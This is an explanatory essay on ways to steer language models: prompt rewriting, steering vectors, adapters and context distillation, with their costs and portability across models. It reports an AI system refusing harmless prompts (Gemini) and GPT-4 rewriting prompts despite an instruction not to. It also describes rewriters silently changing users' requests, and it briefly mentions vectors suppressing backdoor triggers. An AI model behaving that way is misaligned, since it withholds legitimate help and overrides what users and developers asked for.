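| Text-to-LoRA | A task description | An adapter | Existing adapters or correct answers | Weights, and gradients in training |
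| Doc-to-LoRA | A document | An adapter | The target's own answers with the document in its prompt | Activations and weights, and gradients in training |
| LatentQA | A question and the wanted answer | Changes to activations or weights | Correct answers about activations | Activations, weights and gradients for every request |

Activation and weight changes can produce behaviours that text cannot, but none of these experiments shows a useful one. PSR and Doc-to-LoRA both learn to copy what the target does when it has the right text in its prompt, so where PSR beats the prompt on personas, it probably produces the same behaviour more consistently, which is a gain in control. A single steering vector can even fail to convey what a sentence can, as the instructions about two or three sections showed, while an adapter can store a good part of a document.

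An advantage of activations and adapters is that their strength can be adjusted by number. The owner can raise α from 1 to 1.2, and LatentSkill offers the same kind of control over an adapter, but a rewriting model can only change the wording, for example from "be careful about dates" to "be very careful about dates". However, a given strength doesn't have the same effect in every case. Wu and colleagues had to choose the best strength separately for each concept, and Heyman and Vandeputte searched for the value that gave the coherence they wanted. The owner would need to test strengths on her own conversations in a similar way, and watch for the strength at which customers start getting worse answers to other questions.

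A rewritten prompt is much easier to inspect than an adapter. Anyone can read "If it is not there, say so and do not estimate" and object to it, whereas an adapter consists of many thousands of numbers or more. Keeping the source text, as in *vSFT*, shows what someone asked for, but the hypernetwork may have lost or distorted part of it. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes a partial remedy of loading the adapter and questioning the model without the document. The answers are only as faithful to the document as the hypernetwork is, and they cover only the questions someone thinks to ask.

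LatentQA's decoder could also help here. In one test, a model followed a hidden system prompt to play a famous person, and the decoder helped identify that person from activations on the user's messages alone. This was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than using GPT-4, which could read the whole conversation. The decoder's output might show the owner that a vector has made her assistant cautious about everything, including dates that are plainly in the record. But the decoder can also be wrong, and she can check a sentence herself.

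## Does a rewritten prompt still ask for what the person wanted?

A customer whose message goes through a rewriting model usually doesn't see the new version, and the model's training doesn't ensure that it keeps the original request. BPO learned from preferences between answers, and RLPE learned from the target model's accuracy. High scores usually go with satisfied users, but neither signal directly measures whether the rewrite matches what the person wanted, so a rewrite can score higher because it changes the request. A company can also instruct a rewriting model to apply company policies, which may differ from the customer's wishes.

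Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 customers type "what about my lamp". Seventy want to know when their refund will arrive, and thirty want a replacement. If the assistant receives the message as typed, it gives a general answer that covers both, and everyone rates it 0.6. A rewriting model turns the message into "When will the refund for my lamp arrive?" The seventy now rate the answer 0.9 and the thirty rate it 0.1. The average rating rises from 0.60 to 0.66, so training favours the rewrite, even though thirty customers who wanted a replacement now get an answer about refunds. P-Aligner judges each answer against the original request, but that wouldn't catch this error, because the original message fits both readings.

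### Filling in, adding and dropping

A rewrite can fill in something the person left open, such as the style of a picture. It can add something the provider wants, such as a warning. It can also drop or change something the person meant. The words alone often don't show which it has done. For example, BPO often adds a request for more detail, which helps a customer who hadn't thought about the length of the answer but overrides one who wanted a yes or no.

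Filling in details that a prompt leaves out can help. *PromptSculptor* (2025) describes a system that rewrites prompts for image generators. Twenty volunteers wrote 60 prompts, using abstract words and metaphors to keep them vague. They rated the first images from 0 to 100 and counted how many times they had to change the prompt before they were satisfied. PromptSculptor got the highest ratings and needed the fewest changes of the methods tested. The people who wrote the prompts also judged the results, which is unusual in this research. But because the prompts were deliberately vague, they gave the system few specific instructions that it could override.

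Some systems deliberately change prompts to include what the provider wants. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) presents a safeguard that rewrites risky requests. In its evaluation, a language model rates each rewrite from 1 to 10, based on whether it removes harmful intent, preserves the intent of the benign parts and makes the request clearer. A rewrite can therefore earn a high rating for removing what the person asked for. The usual alternative is a refusal, so someone with a borderline request may still be better off with the rewrite, but they need to know that the model answered a different request.

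### DALL-E 2 and the words on the signs

Image generators offer the best-documented examples of rewriting in public products. In 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique to make its image generator DALL-E 2 better reflect the diversity of the world's population in pictures of people. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company applied the technique "at the system level" when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. The announcement doesn't mention any change to the prompt.

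Pictures of signs led users to infer that OpenAI was adding words to their DALL-E 2 prompts. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research requested "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". OpenAI's software had probably added "black" to the end of the prompt, and the image model rendered it as the sign's text. A similar request for a stick figure produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE". Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt.

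An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts. If a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". Outsiders still had to infer which words it added to any particular prompt, and the company declined to give the magazine access for its own tests.

The added words filled a gap in the firefighter prompt with details OpenAI chose, but the same kind of addition changed the content of the pictures with signs. OpenAI's internal evaluation found that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This measures whether OpenAI reached its own goal, but not whether each person got the picture they had in mind, so the evaluation couldn't distinguish the two cases.

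A provider can pursue the same goal without editing users' requests. For DALL-E 3, the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad training-data filters for sexual and violent images and relied on more specific ones. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this reduced the model's bias against generating images of women, because the broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of such images from the training data.

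### What Google said about Gemini

In February 2024, Google paused its chatbot Gemini's ability to generate images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke" after Gemini produced images that misrepresented the race of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

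A day later, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

The Gemini case shows that a provider's goal can override what people asked for, but Google's account doesn't establish that prompt rewriting was the cause. Raghavan doesn't mention rewriting, and "tuning" could refer to a rewriting step like the one in DALL-E 2, a standing instruction, or fine-tuning, which often affects more than its developers intend. Any of these could have produced the historical images.

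Raghavan also said that someone who asks Gemini for football players may want a range of people, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, and so should someone who asks for people in a particular historical setting. Historical requests are the hardest to handle in software. "A soldier at the Battle of Hastings" specifies neither race nor gender, so OpenAI's rule for DALL-E 2, as announced, would treat both as open, even though most people who type it would consider both settled. Checking for missing words isn't enough, because a rewriting model has to work out what a request implies as well as what it states.

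### An experiment with DALL-E 3

OpenAI made prompt rewriting a standard part of DALL-E 3. In ChatGPT, the language model writes the image prompts and can refuse to write one, according to OpenAI. When developers used the image model through OpenAI's programming interface, GPT-4 also rewrote each prompt by default, typically adding detail or restructuring it. The interface returned the revised prompt to the developer, and the developer's users would see it only if the developer chose to show it.

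Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, tested the effect of this rewriting in two randomised experiments. In the first, in December 2023, 1,893 people were each given one of 15 images to reproduce and one of three systems to use: DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Each was paid $4, and the most successful fifth earned an $8 bonus. None of them knew that GPT-4 might be changing their prompts.

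The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and measured how similar they were to the target using CLIP, a network that turns images into vectors so that similar images have vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between a generated image's vector and the target's, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

In the second experiment, in mid-2025, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief. One brief described a family-owned brewery in Vermont and required a pine tree, hops and barley. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared pairs of logos and chose the one that better fitted the brief. From nearly 21 million comparisons, Jahani and colleagues estimated a strength β for each logo. In the standard form of this model, logo i beats logo j with probability

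1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

The table shows the average gain over people who used DALL-E 2. For the first row, the researchers took the prompts people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3.

| System | Copying a picture (similarity) | Designing a logo (β) |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 with prompts written for DALL-E 2 | +0.0084 | +0.748 |
| DALL-E 3, told to leave prompts alone | +0.0164 | +0.808 |
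| DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting | +0.0069 | +0.834 |

In the copying task, rewriting removed 58% of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. The whole improvement was only about 0.19 standard deviations, so rewriting removed about 0.11 standard deviations. People whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote did no better than people who wrote prompts for DALL-E 2 that the researchers then ran unchanged on DALL-E 3. About half of DALL-E 3's advantage came from people learning to write longer, more descriptive prompts for it, and rewriting removed roughly as much as this learning had added.

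Jahani and colleagues inspected the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added details or changed the phrasing in ways that didn't suit the goal of making an exact copy. One participant asked for a mostly white painting with some red and blue splatter, "but not too much". A rewriting model that tends to add detail works against a request like that.

The experiment may understate the harm done by rewriting, because many prompts in the group meant to be left alone were rewritten too, though more lightly. OpenAI offered no way to switch rewriting off, according to an earlier version of the paper (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), so the researchers told GPT-4 to leave prompts alone, adapting an instruction from OpenAI's documentation. GPT-4 still modified 59% of the prompts in that group. On a similarity scale where 100 means text identical to the original, the revised prompts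 averaged 77, compared with 44 in the group with ordinary rewriting.

For logos, the result is too uncertain to show that rewriting helped, although the paper's abstract says rewriting can "modestly improve performance" when it fits the task. The estimated gain was 3.2%, with a confidence interval from −5.6% to 12.1%. By the formula, a typical logo made with rewriting would beat a typical logo made without it about 50.7% of the time.

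The logo scores also can't show whether the rewritten prompts still asked for what people wanted. The judge compared each logo with the brief, and nobody recorded what the designer was trying to make. If someone wanted a plain green tree and GPT-4 turned it into an ornate badge, the judge might have preferred the badge. The copying task could detect this kind of change because the target image showed what each person was trying to get.

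### Changed requests in text

With text, researchers usually have no target to compare with, so they ask someone to read both versions of the prompt. Plain rewording causes few problems. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), two annotators compared prompts with model-written paraphrases. One judged that 95% kept the original intent, and the other 91%. At least one of them approved 98.5%, which implies that both approved about 87.5% and that, even on paraphrases, they disagreed in about one case in ten.

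Rewriting a prompt to get a better answer changes more. Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, took real chatbot conversations in which the user had become dissatisfied. They had a model rewrite the message before the complaint, using the earlier conversation as context. When gpt-4o was both the rewriting model and the chatbot, the judge, also gpt-4o, preferred the new answer in about 80% of comparisons. The judge saw each answer with the prompt that had produced it, so it could prefer an answer that fit a question the user hadn't asked.

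Sarkar and colleagues checked for this in 100 of the rewrites. Two people rated each one on a three-point scale for how well it maintained the user's intent. On average, 74% of the rewrites maintained it strongly, 21% somewhat, and 5% scored lower. The researchers call the rewrites overwhelmingly intent-preserving, which is generous, since about a quarter fell short of the top category. The raters were five of the paper's authors, who could only guess what the original users had wanted. With a sample of 100, the true share of low-scoring rewrites could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

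Rewrites that only improved a message's structure or made it more concise mostly kept its intent. Among software questions, the rewrites that kept the intent less well often tried to make the request more specific or to state its goal. These changes should also help most when the model correctly guesses what the user wants. Most of the poorly rated rewrites came from writing tasks, where users had asked for explicit or inappropriate material. The rewriting model turned these requests into ones the provider's policy allowed, and often changed their intent completely.

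A more recent experiment shows how a score can hide such changes. In *Deep Interaction* (2026), a person edits a model's written reasoning, and a rewriting model turns the edit into a new prompt. GPT-4o judged 87.2% of 617 rewrites faithful to the person's correction. The target model corrected its mistake after 89.0% of the faithful rewrites and 69.6% of the 79 unfaithful ones. The paper presents the second figure as a sign of robustness, which it is for someone who only wants the right answer. But a training process that rewarded correct answers would also have rewarded 55 of the 79 unfaithful rewrites.

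For exam questions, checking whether the model's answer is correct is a reasonable way to test whether a rewritten prompt still asks for what the person wanted, because nearly everyone wants the right answer. This works less well for a customer's message, because the rewriting model may have changed which answer would be right.

### Can a person check a rewrite by reading it?

Rewritten prompts are readable, unlike changes in activations or weights, and the image generators show how much this can help. With DALL-E 3, researchers could compare each revised prompt with the original to see what GPT-4 had added, whereas DALL-E 2 users had to trick the system into printing its additions on signs. The shop's owner could store both versions of every message and search the rewrites for dates that no customer had mentioned. She could also correct a rewrite before sending it.

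A reader can tell whether a rewritten prompt asks for the same thing as the original, but not whether the target model will do it. GEPA's trivia about honey and sleeping dolphins drastically lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics test, though a reader would have thought it odd but harmless. People who read the strings from Bhargava and colleagues' search can likewise tell almost nothing about their effect.

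Khashabi and colleagues called a related problem with soft prompts "prompt waywardness". A person might try to read a soft prompt by replacing each learned vector with the word whose vector is nearest. They found soft prompts that performed one task well while their nearest words described a different or even contradictory task. This is a strong argument against trusting such translations, but it applies less directly to rewriting models, which produce text that a person can inspect and that the target model receives unchanged.

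The value of reading a rewritten prompt therefore depends on how the developer trained the rewriting model. BPO learned from ordinary sentences, so its additions mostly mean what they appear to mean. Rewarding an optimiser only for the target model's accuracy does nothing to keep its prompts sensible, although a penalty for moving away from normal language can help. RLPE's prompts were readable anyway, but the owner would still have to test them, because the assistant may ignore even a clear instruction such as "If it is not there, say so and do not estimate".

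Customers can judge better than the owner whether a rewrite kept their meaning, because they know what they wanted. But each customer sees only one answer, which makes the rewrite's effect harder for them to judge than for the owner.

### Showing, asking and switching off

The simplest remedy is to show people the rewrite, with the changes marked, before the target model receives it. The marks help because a missing condition can be harder to notice than an added sentence. People in the copying experiment had at least ten attempts, so if they had seen GPT-4's additions, they could have objected to them in their next attempt. It is unknown whether this would have recovered the lost performance, because the researchers hid the rewriting from everyone. Showing the rewrite also takes time, and a customer asking about a lamp may approve any rewrite they are shown.

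Asking a question first works better when the message is truly ambiguous. Sarkar and colleagues recommend this early in a conversation, when a rewriting model has little to go on. Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't test follow-up questions, but they found that rewrites worked better in conversations of at least five turns. With gpt-4o-mini, for instance, the answer to the rewritten prompt beat the original answer 81% of the time in these conversations and 68% in shorter ones. They also found that plausible assumptions behind a rewrite didn't always improve the answer.

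The made-up lamp messages show when a question is worth asking. Suppose the assistant asks "Do you mean the refund or a replacement?" and everyone then rates the answer 0.9, minus a penalty for the inconvenience. Guessing "refund" averaged 0.66, so asking is better if the penalty is less than 0.24. If 95 of the 100 customers wanted the refund, guessing would average 0.86, and asking would be better only if the penalty were less than 0.04. Asking everyone would then probably annoy more people than it helped. But the average doesn't show that five customers would get the wrong answer, so the owner should also consider how much harm a wrong guess would do.

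A switch that actually stops the rewriting would let people decide for themselves whether they want it. The DALL-E 3 experiment shows why an instruction in the prompt is a poor substitute. Providers have good reasons not to let people turn off changes made for safety, but they could still tell people when they make one. They have much less reason to stop people from turning off changes that only aim at a better picture or a fuller answer.

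Developers can also limit how much a rewriting model may change. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, built a system for small models that leaves well-written prompts alone. For other prompts, it can correct errors, improve the phrasing or add up to three short facts. It checks that names, numbers and quotations survive, and rejects an edited prompt x′ if

D(x, x′) = 1 − sim(x, x′)

exceeds a fixed limit, where sim measures how similar the wording is to that of the original prompt x. If every edit fails the checks, the target gets the original. On three reasoning benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 63.7% to 66.0% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 70.1% to 71.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Three less restrained prompt optimisers made both models worse, although each optimiser had to rely on the same small model for its own calls.

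Similar wording is only a rough guide to similar meaning. "Please do not cancel my order" and "please do cancel my order" share five words but have opposite meanings, while "leave my order in place" looks quite different from the first but means the same. Shim and colleagues therefore also use models to check each edit for faithfulness, but these models can make mistakes too. The added facts are a particular risk for the shop, because a plausible sentence about how long refunds usually take could lead to another invented date.

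Another safeguard is to add text to the customer's message instead of replacing it, as advisor models do. The assistant still receives every word the customer wrote, and the owner can tell it to follow the original wherever the added text conflicts with it. This prevents a rewriting model from deleting a condition, but the added text can still change the meaning of what came before it, as "black" did at the end of an unfinished sentence about a sign.

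## What does each method cost, who can use it, and does it survive a change of model?

Every rule or example that the shop's owner adds to a prompt costs a little each time a customer writes, because providers charge by the token and the model reads the whole prompt for every request. Fine-tuning costs money once, and the owner may then be able to drop the prompt. Google Cloud and Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* both list shorter prompts among the reasons to fine-tune. Whether this saves money depends mostly on the price of a repeated prompt and the price of using the fine-tuned model.

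### When training pays for itself

Suppose the shop's prompt is 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Each request also contains 500 tokens of order record and customer message, and the reply takes 200 tokens. The owner uses Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. According to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, in late November 2026 this model cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens on the global service, and 10% more for both on a regional service.

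Training cost $3 per million tokens, and each pass through the examples was billed. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Three passes through 500 examples of 700 tokens each would total 1.05 million tokens and cost the owner $3.15.

Caching makes the prompt much cheaper. Google charged $0.03 per million cached tokens for this model, a tenth of the normal price. A provider can store the activations a model has computed for the beginning of a text and reuse them when another request begins with exactly the same text. The replies don't get worse, but the owner has to put the fixed prompt before the order record.

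Let C be the cost of training, P the length of the prompt and a the price of each prompt token. The other input tokens and the reply together cost R per request, and the trained model costs k times as much per token as the original. Training has paid for itself after

N = C / ( P × a − (k − 1) × R )

requests. If the expression in brackets is zero or negative, training never pays. On Google's global service k is 1, and on a regional service it is 1.5. The results are:

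| Service | Full price for the prompt | Cached prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Global, k = 1 | 5,250 requests | 52,500 requests |
| Regional, k = 1.5 | About 10,400 requests | Never |

For example, on the regional service the cached prompt costs $0.000066 per request. Dropping it saves that amount, but the trained model's higher price adds about $0.00036 to the cost of the rest of the request. Dropping the prompt would save money only if it were longer than about 10,800 tokens. Customers who train with reinforcement learning have to pay the higher price, because Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists only American and European endpoints for the resulting models.

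Long replies also reduce the savings from training when k is 1.5. Google charges the same rate for a model's reasoning as for its reply, so an assistant that generates a few hundred tokens of reasoning before replying has a much higher R. Once reasoning and reply together exceed 420 tokens, training never recovers its cost on the regional service, even without caching.

Caching doesn't always save a small shop money. If the owner sets up the cache herself, Google also charges $1 per million tokens for each hour of storage, or 0.2 cents an hour for this prompt. With fewer than four requests an hour, storage would cost her more than caching saved.

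Making the examples can easily cost more than all of this. If an employee paid $20 an hour needs three minutes to write and check each example, 500 of them cost $500. On the global service without caching, this raises the break-even point from 5,250 requests to about 840,000, which a shop with 100 messages a day would take 23 years to reach.

Hosting fees can rule out training for small customers. Microsoft charges by the hour for a deployed fine-tuned model, whether or not anyone uses it. At a made-up rate of $1 an hour, a 30-day month costs $720. The shop saves $0.0006 per request by dropping the uncached prompt, so it would need 1.2 million requests a month to cover the fee. The same arithmetic applies to renting a graphics processor to run an open model, which most people have to do before they can use a steering vector.

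Recent price changes add to the cost advantage of prompts. Google charges 10% of the normal input price for cached tokens with its Gemini 3 models, but 5% with Gemini 4. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same reduction between gpt-6-astra and its successor, gpt-6.2-astra. With the cheaper gpt-6.2-sol, caching the shop's prompt for 30 minutes costs 0.5 cents, and each later use costs 0.02 cents. Over ten requests in that time, the prompt would cost 0.68 cents, compared with 4 cents without caching.

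So for most small users, saving tokens is a poor reason to fine-tune compared with quality, speed or prompts that have become very long.

### Training a model to behave as if it had the prompt

A fine-tuned model may still need a prompt. Microsoft recommends including the best instructions in every training example, and warns that a fine-tuned model may not perform as expected with a different system message. Anyone who follows this advice has to keep paying for the prompt's tokens. To avoid this cost, they have to leave the prompt out of the training examples and still get replies that follow it.

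Context distillation does this by using the prompted model as the teacher. Let u be the prompt, θ₀ the original weights and x a customer's message. Training looks for new weights θ that minimise the average over many messages of

KL( p_θ₀(y | u, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) ).

The original model acts as the teacher and sees the prompt, while the new model is trained without it. Suppose the original model begins its reply to the lamp question with "I" 90% of the time with the prompt and 20% of the time without it. At the start of training, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of "I" is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, so training raises that score. The slope reaches zero when the new model also begins with "I" 90% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on an employee's reply that begins with "I" would keep pushing that probability towards 100%.

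Fine-tuning services generally accept example texts, not probabilities, but this is less of an obstacle than it seems. The KL divergence equals

−Σ p_θ₀(y | u, x) log p_θ(y | x) − H,

where H is the entropy of the teacher's replies, a measure of how varied they are, and doesn't depend on θ. The remaining term is the average supervised loss on replies that the teacher writes. The owner can therefore let the assistant answer 500 old messages with the prompt, delete the prompt from the records and fine-tune on the rest. At the global prices above, writing those replies costs about 63 cents, which is far less than paying an employee. The new model will also copy the teacher's mistakes unless someone removes them first.

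*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the method. Their prompt contained 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. At about 4,600 words, it took up much of the context window. After distillation, the model did roughly as well on their tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as it had with the prompt.

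A year later, Snell, Klein and Zhong extended the idea to reasoning in *Learning by Distilling Context*. Their teacher received instructions and worked through problems step by step, and the student learned to give only the final answer, for example when adding eight-digit numbers. On a test of turning questions into database queries, distilling worked examples did 9% better than fine-tuning on them directly. This suggests that an owner can teach a model more from a few good examples by first putting them in a prompt.

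Later work has concentrated on long documents, where a trained prefix saves more memory. In *Cartridges*, from 2025, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a prefix for each document and left the model's weights unchanged. They had the model write conversations about the document, then trained the prefix to reproduce the answers the model gave with the document in its context. On difficult long-context tests, the model did as well with the prefix as with the full document, and used 38.6 times less memory. Training the prefix to predict the document's text instead worked much less well.

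Distillation can lose a lot when there are too few examples, as it did with 100 generated questions in the Doc-to-LoRA experiments. Those experiments tested facts, though, and the shop's rule about dates is much simpler to learn. The assistant may still break the rule when it gets a kind of message that the 500 examples didn't cover, since the rule won't be in the text it reads.

A distilled model is also harder for the owner to edit than a prompt. If the shop starts recording estimated refund dates, she can change one sentence of a prompt in a minute, but to change a distilled model she has to generate new replies and train again.

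### Who can change what in late 2026

Anyone can write a prompt, but the companies with the strongest models have made it harder for customers to fine-tune them. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. In July it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop new fine-tuning for its remaining self-service customers.

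| Provider | Models that customers can train | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 models; some Gemma, Llama and Qwen models | No training price for any Gemini 4 model |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini and GPT-5; four open models | GPT-5 for approved customers only; hourly hosting fee |
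| Together AI | Many models with open weights | Some trained models can't run on its dedicated endpoints |

OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers can train GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI will shut down both models on 14 January 2027, along with every version customers have fine-tuned from them, so a model trained in early January would last less than two weeks. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement but lists no training price for it, so these customers will have to go back to prompts or move to another provider.

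Some of them could move to Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own service. In February 2026, Microsoft told customers that from April it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o, and it plans to keep those models running until 31 March 2027. In May, it opened reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to approved customers. But even GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI will shut it down on its own service in December 2026.

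Google still lets customers train fairly recent models. It offers supervised fine-tuning for all the Gemini models in the table, preference training for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite, and reinforcement learning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. Customers supply the examples, preferences or reward functions, and those who use reinforcement learning get an adapter rather than a full set of new weights.

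At these companies, the owner therefore has to choose between prompting the newest model and fine-tuning an older or smaller one. Experiments that compare prompts with training on the same model don't test this choice. If a newer model follows her rule about dates without training, the advantage of training the older one may not matter.

Open weights remove most of these restrictions. Together AI trains either adapters or all the weights of many open models, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes the same two options for models such as Llama 3.1. Someone who downloads the weights can keep using the model as long as they have a machine to run it on.

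Changing activations is still almost entirely limited to people who run their own models. Google and Microsoft both list supervised, preference and reinforcement training as ways to customise a model, but neither lists adding a vector to a layer, and OpenAI has no price for it. Providers could technically sell this as a service. In late 2024 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, launched an interface that let developers strengthen or weaken features inside two Llama models. Researchers now work on the hidden layers directly, as Cammarata hoped people soon would, but ordinary customers of large providers still type prompts.

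### What happens to a prompt when the model changes

The 2020 argument for prompts was that people can reuse them with the next model, while work on the hidden layers has to start again. A new model will accept an old prompt, but the prompt may not have the same effect. Keeping the text itself is easy. When OpenAI closes its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026, customers will lose only convenience, because they can copy the text into their own software.

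The best-known evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when prompted to. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped even sound programs from running.

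The formatting problem shows that a prompt can stop working even when the model is no less capable. A programmer could fix it by asking for bare code or removing the marks, but only after noticing it. The two versions were three months apart and had the same name, so a prompt can fail without the user choosing to change models. Customers can avoid this by requesting a dated version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, until the provider retires it.

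Other results suggest that prompts can survive a change of model. The instructions GEPA produced for a small Qwen model also helped GPT-4.1 Mini, while RLPE's prompt writer helped some new target models and hurt others. The owner's rule, "If the record has no date, say so", should carry over better than an adjective that happens to raise one model's score.

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and the new model before switching. The owner could keep 200 old conversations for this test, including some in which the record does contain a date. She would need them fairly often, since GPT-5 will shut down after 16 months and GPT-4.1 after 21. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the end of GPT-4.1 only three months ahead.

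### Moving a steering vector

A steering vector is a list of numbers whose effect depends on how a particular network organises its activations. A fine-tuned model starts with the same organisation as the model it was made from, so a vector that works in one has a good chance of working in the other.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tested this on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They gave a model pairs of requests, one with an instruction such as "use only lowercase letters" and one without it. The average difference between the activations at the last token gives a direction z of length 1. During a reply, the software changes the activations h to

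h + (m − h·z) z,

where h·z measures how far h already points in that direction, and m is the average of this measure on requests that contain the instruction. If m is 5 and h·z is 2, the software adds 3z. It adds nothing if h·z is already 5, so the method avoids pushing every token equally hard.

Across four instruction-tuned models, steering vectors raised compliance with formatting rules from about 10% to about 30% when the request didn't mention the rule. With the rule in the prompt, the models complied 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and steering significantly improved compliance in two of the four. The vectors were therefore a weak substitute for a written instruction, though they could reinforce one.

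Stolfo and colleagues then took vectors from the instruction-tuned Gemma models and used them in the corresponding base models. To the researchers' surprise, these vectors steered the base models better than vectors made from the base models themselves. A likely explanation is that instruction tuning leaves the directions mostly in place and makes the difference between "with the instruction" and "without it" clearer. But each instruction-tuned model was made from its base model, so the result doesn't show that a vector would still work in the next generation, which may be a new network trained from scratch.

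Copying a vector's numbers from one model to an unrelated one doesn't work. Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 activations per token at each layer and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, so a vector from one doesn't fit the other. Even when two models are the same size, the same position in the vector can represent different things in each. If model A uses its first number for caution and model B uses its second, the vector (1, 0) makes A more cautious and does something else to B.

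A learned map can translate between them. A researcher runs both models on the same texts and finds the matrix M and the constant vector b that minimise

Σ ‖ M h_A + b − h_B ‖²,

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same text. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so b cancels and the translated vector is simply Mv. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, from 2025, Oozeer and colleagues used learned maps between activation spaces to transfer vectors that controlled refusals and suppressed hidden triggers. They worked with models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

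This is close to what the commenter in 2020 wanted, which was to find a concept in one model and locate its match in the next. It also partly answers the objection that nobody could tell whether a match was correct, because researchers can check how well the map predicts the second model's activations on new texts and whether the translated vector changes behaviour as intended. Passing both checks still doesn't prove that the two models represent the concept in the same way.

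Translating the vector usually wouldn't be worth the effort for the owner. Her vector came from "I check every record" and "I make things up", and she can run both sentences through the new model in a few seconds, though she would still have to choose a layer and test strengths again. A map makes more sense when the original vector took a lot of training, or when nobody kept the texts that produced it.

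### Moving an adapter

An adapter is tied to its model in the same way, because it is a change to particular weight matrices. If the new model's matrices have another shape, the adapter doesn't fit. If the shape is the same, one can at least try

θ_new + (θ_old, tuned − θ_old),

which adds the old fine-tuning to the new model's weights. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, from 2025, Lin and colleagues did this with all the weights of two successive Llama models. They added the difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.0 8B to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Without further training, the result did better on some benchmarks than Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The two base models are close relatives, and the method should get less reliable as models move further apart.

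Retraining works more generally. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang et al., 2024) had a language model write new training questions resembling the original ones. The old model answered them with its adapter, and a new adapter learned to give the same answers on the new model. The new adapters mostly did as well as the old ones or better, including when the two models came from different families. This is similar to context distillation, except that the teacher has an adapter instead of a prompt.

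Customers of a hosted service can do this only while the old model is running. Someone with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would have to collect its answers before 14 January 2027. If they kept the original examples, they could use them to train another model. At Google's prices for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this would cost the shop another $3.15.

### Which part of the 2020 claim holds

The claim holds for the finished products. A prompt can be given to any model that reads its language, and often keeps much of its effect. But the numbers in a vector or adapter are useful only in the model they came from, its close relatives, or a model for which someone has learned a translation.

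The claim is much less convincing when applied to how much work has to be redone. The sentences behind a steering vector and the conversations behind an adapter are text, so they carry over to a new model as easily as a prompt does. If the owner has kept that text, repeating the computation takes little work. Most of the work is checking whether the assistant still behaves as she wants, which she also has to do with a prompt.
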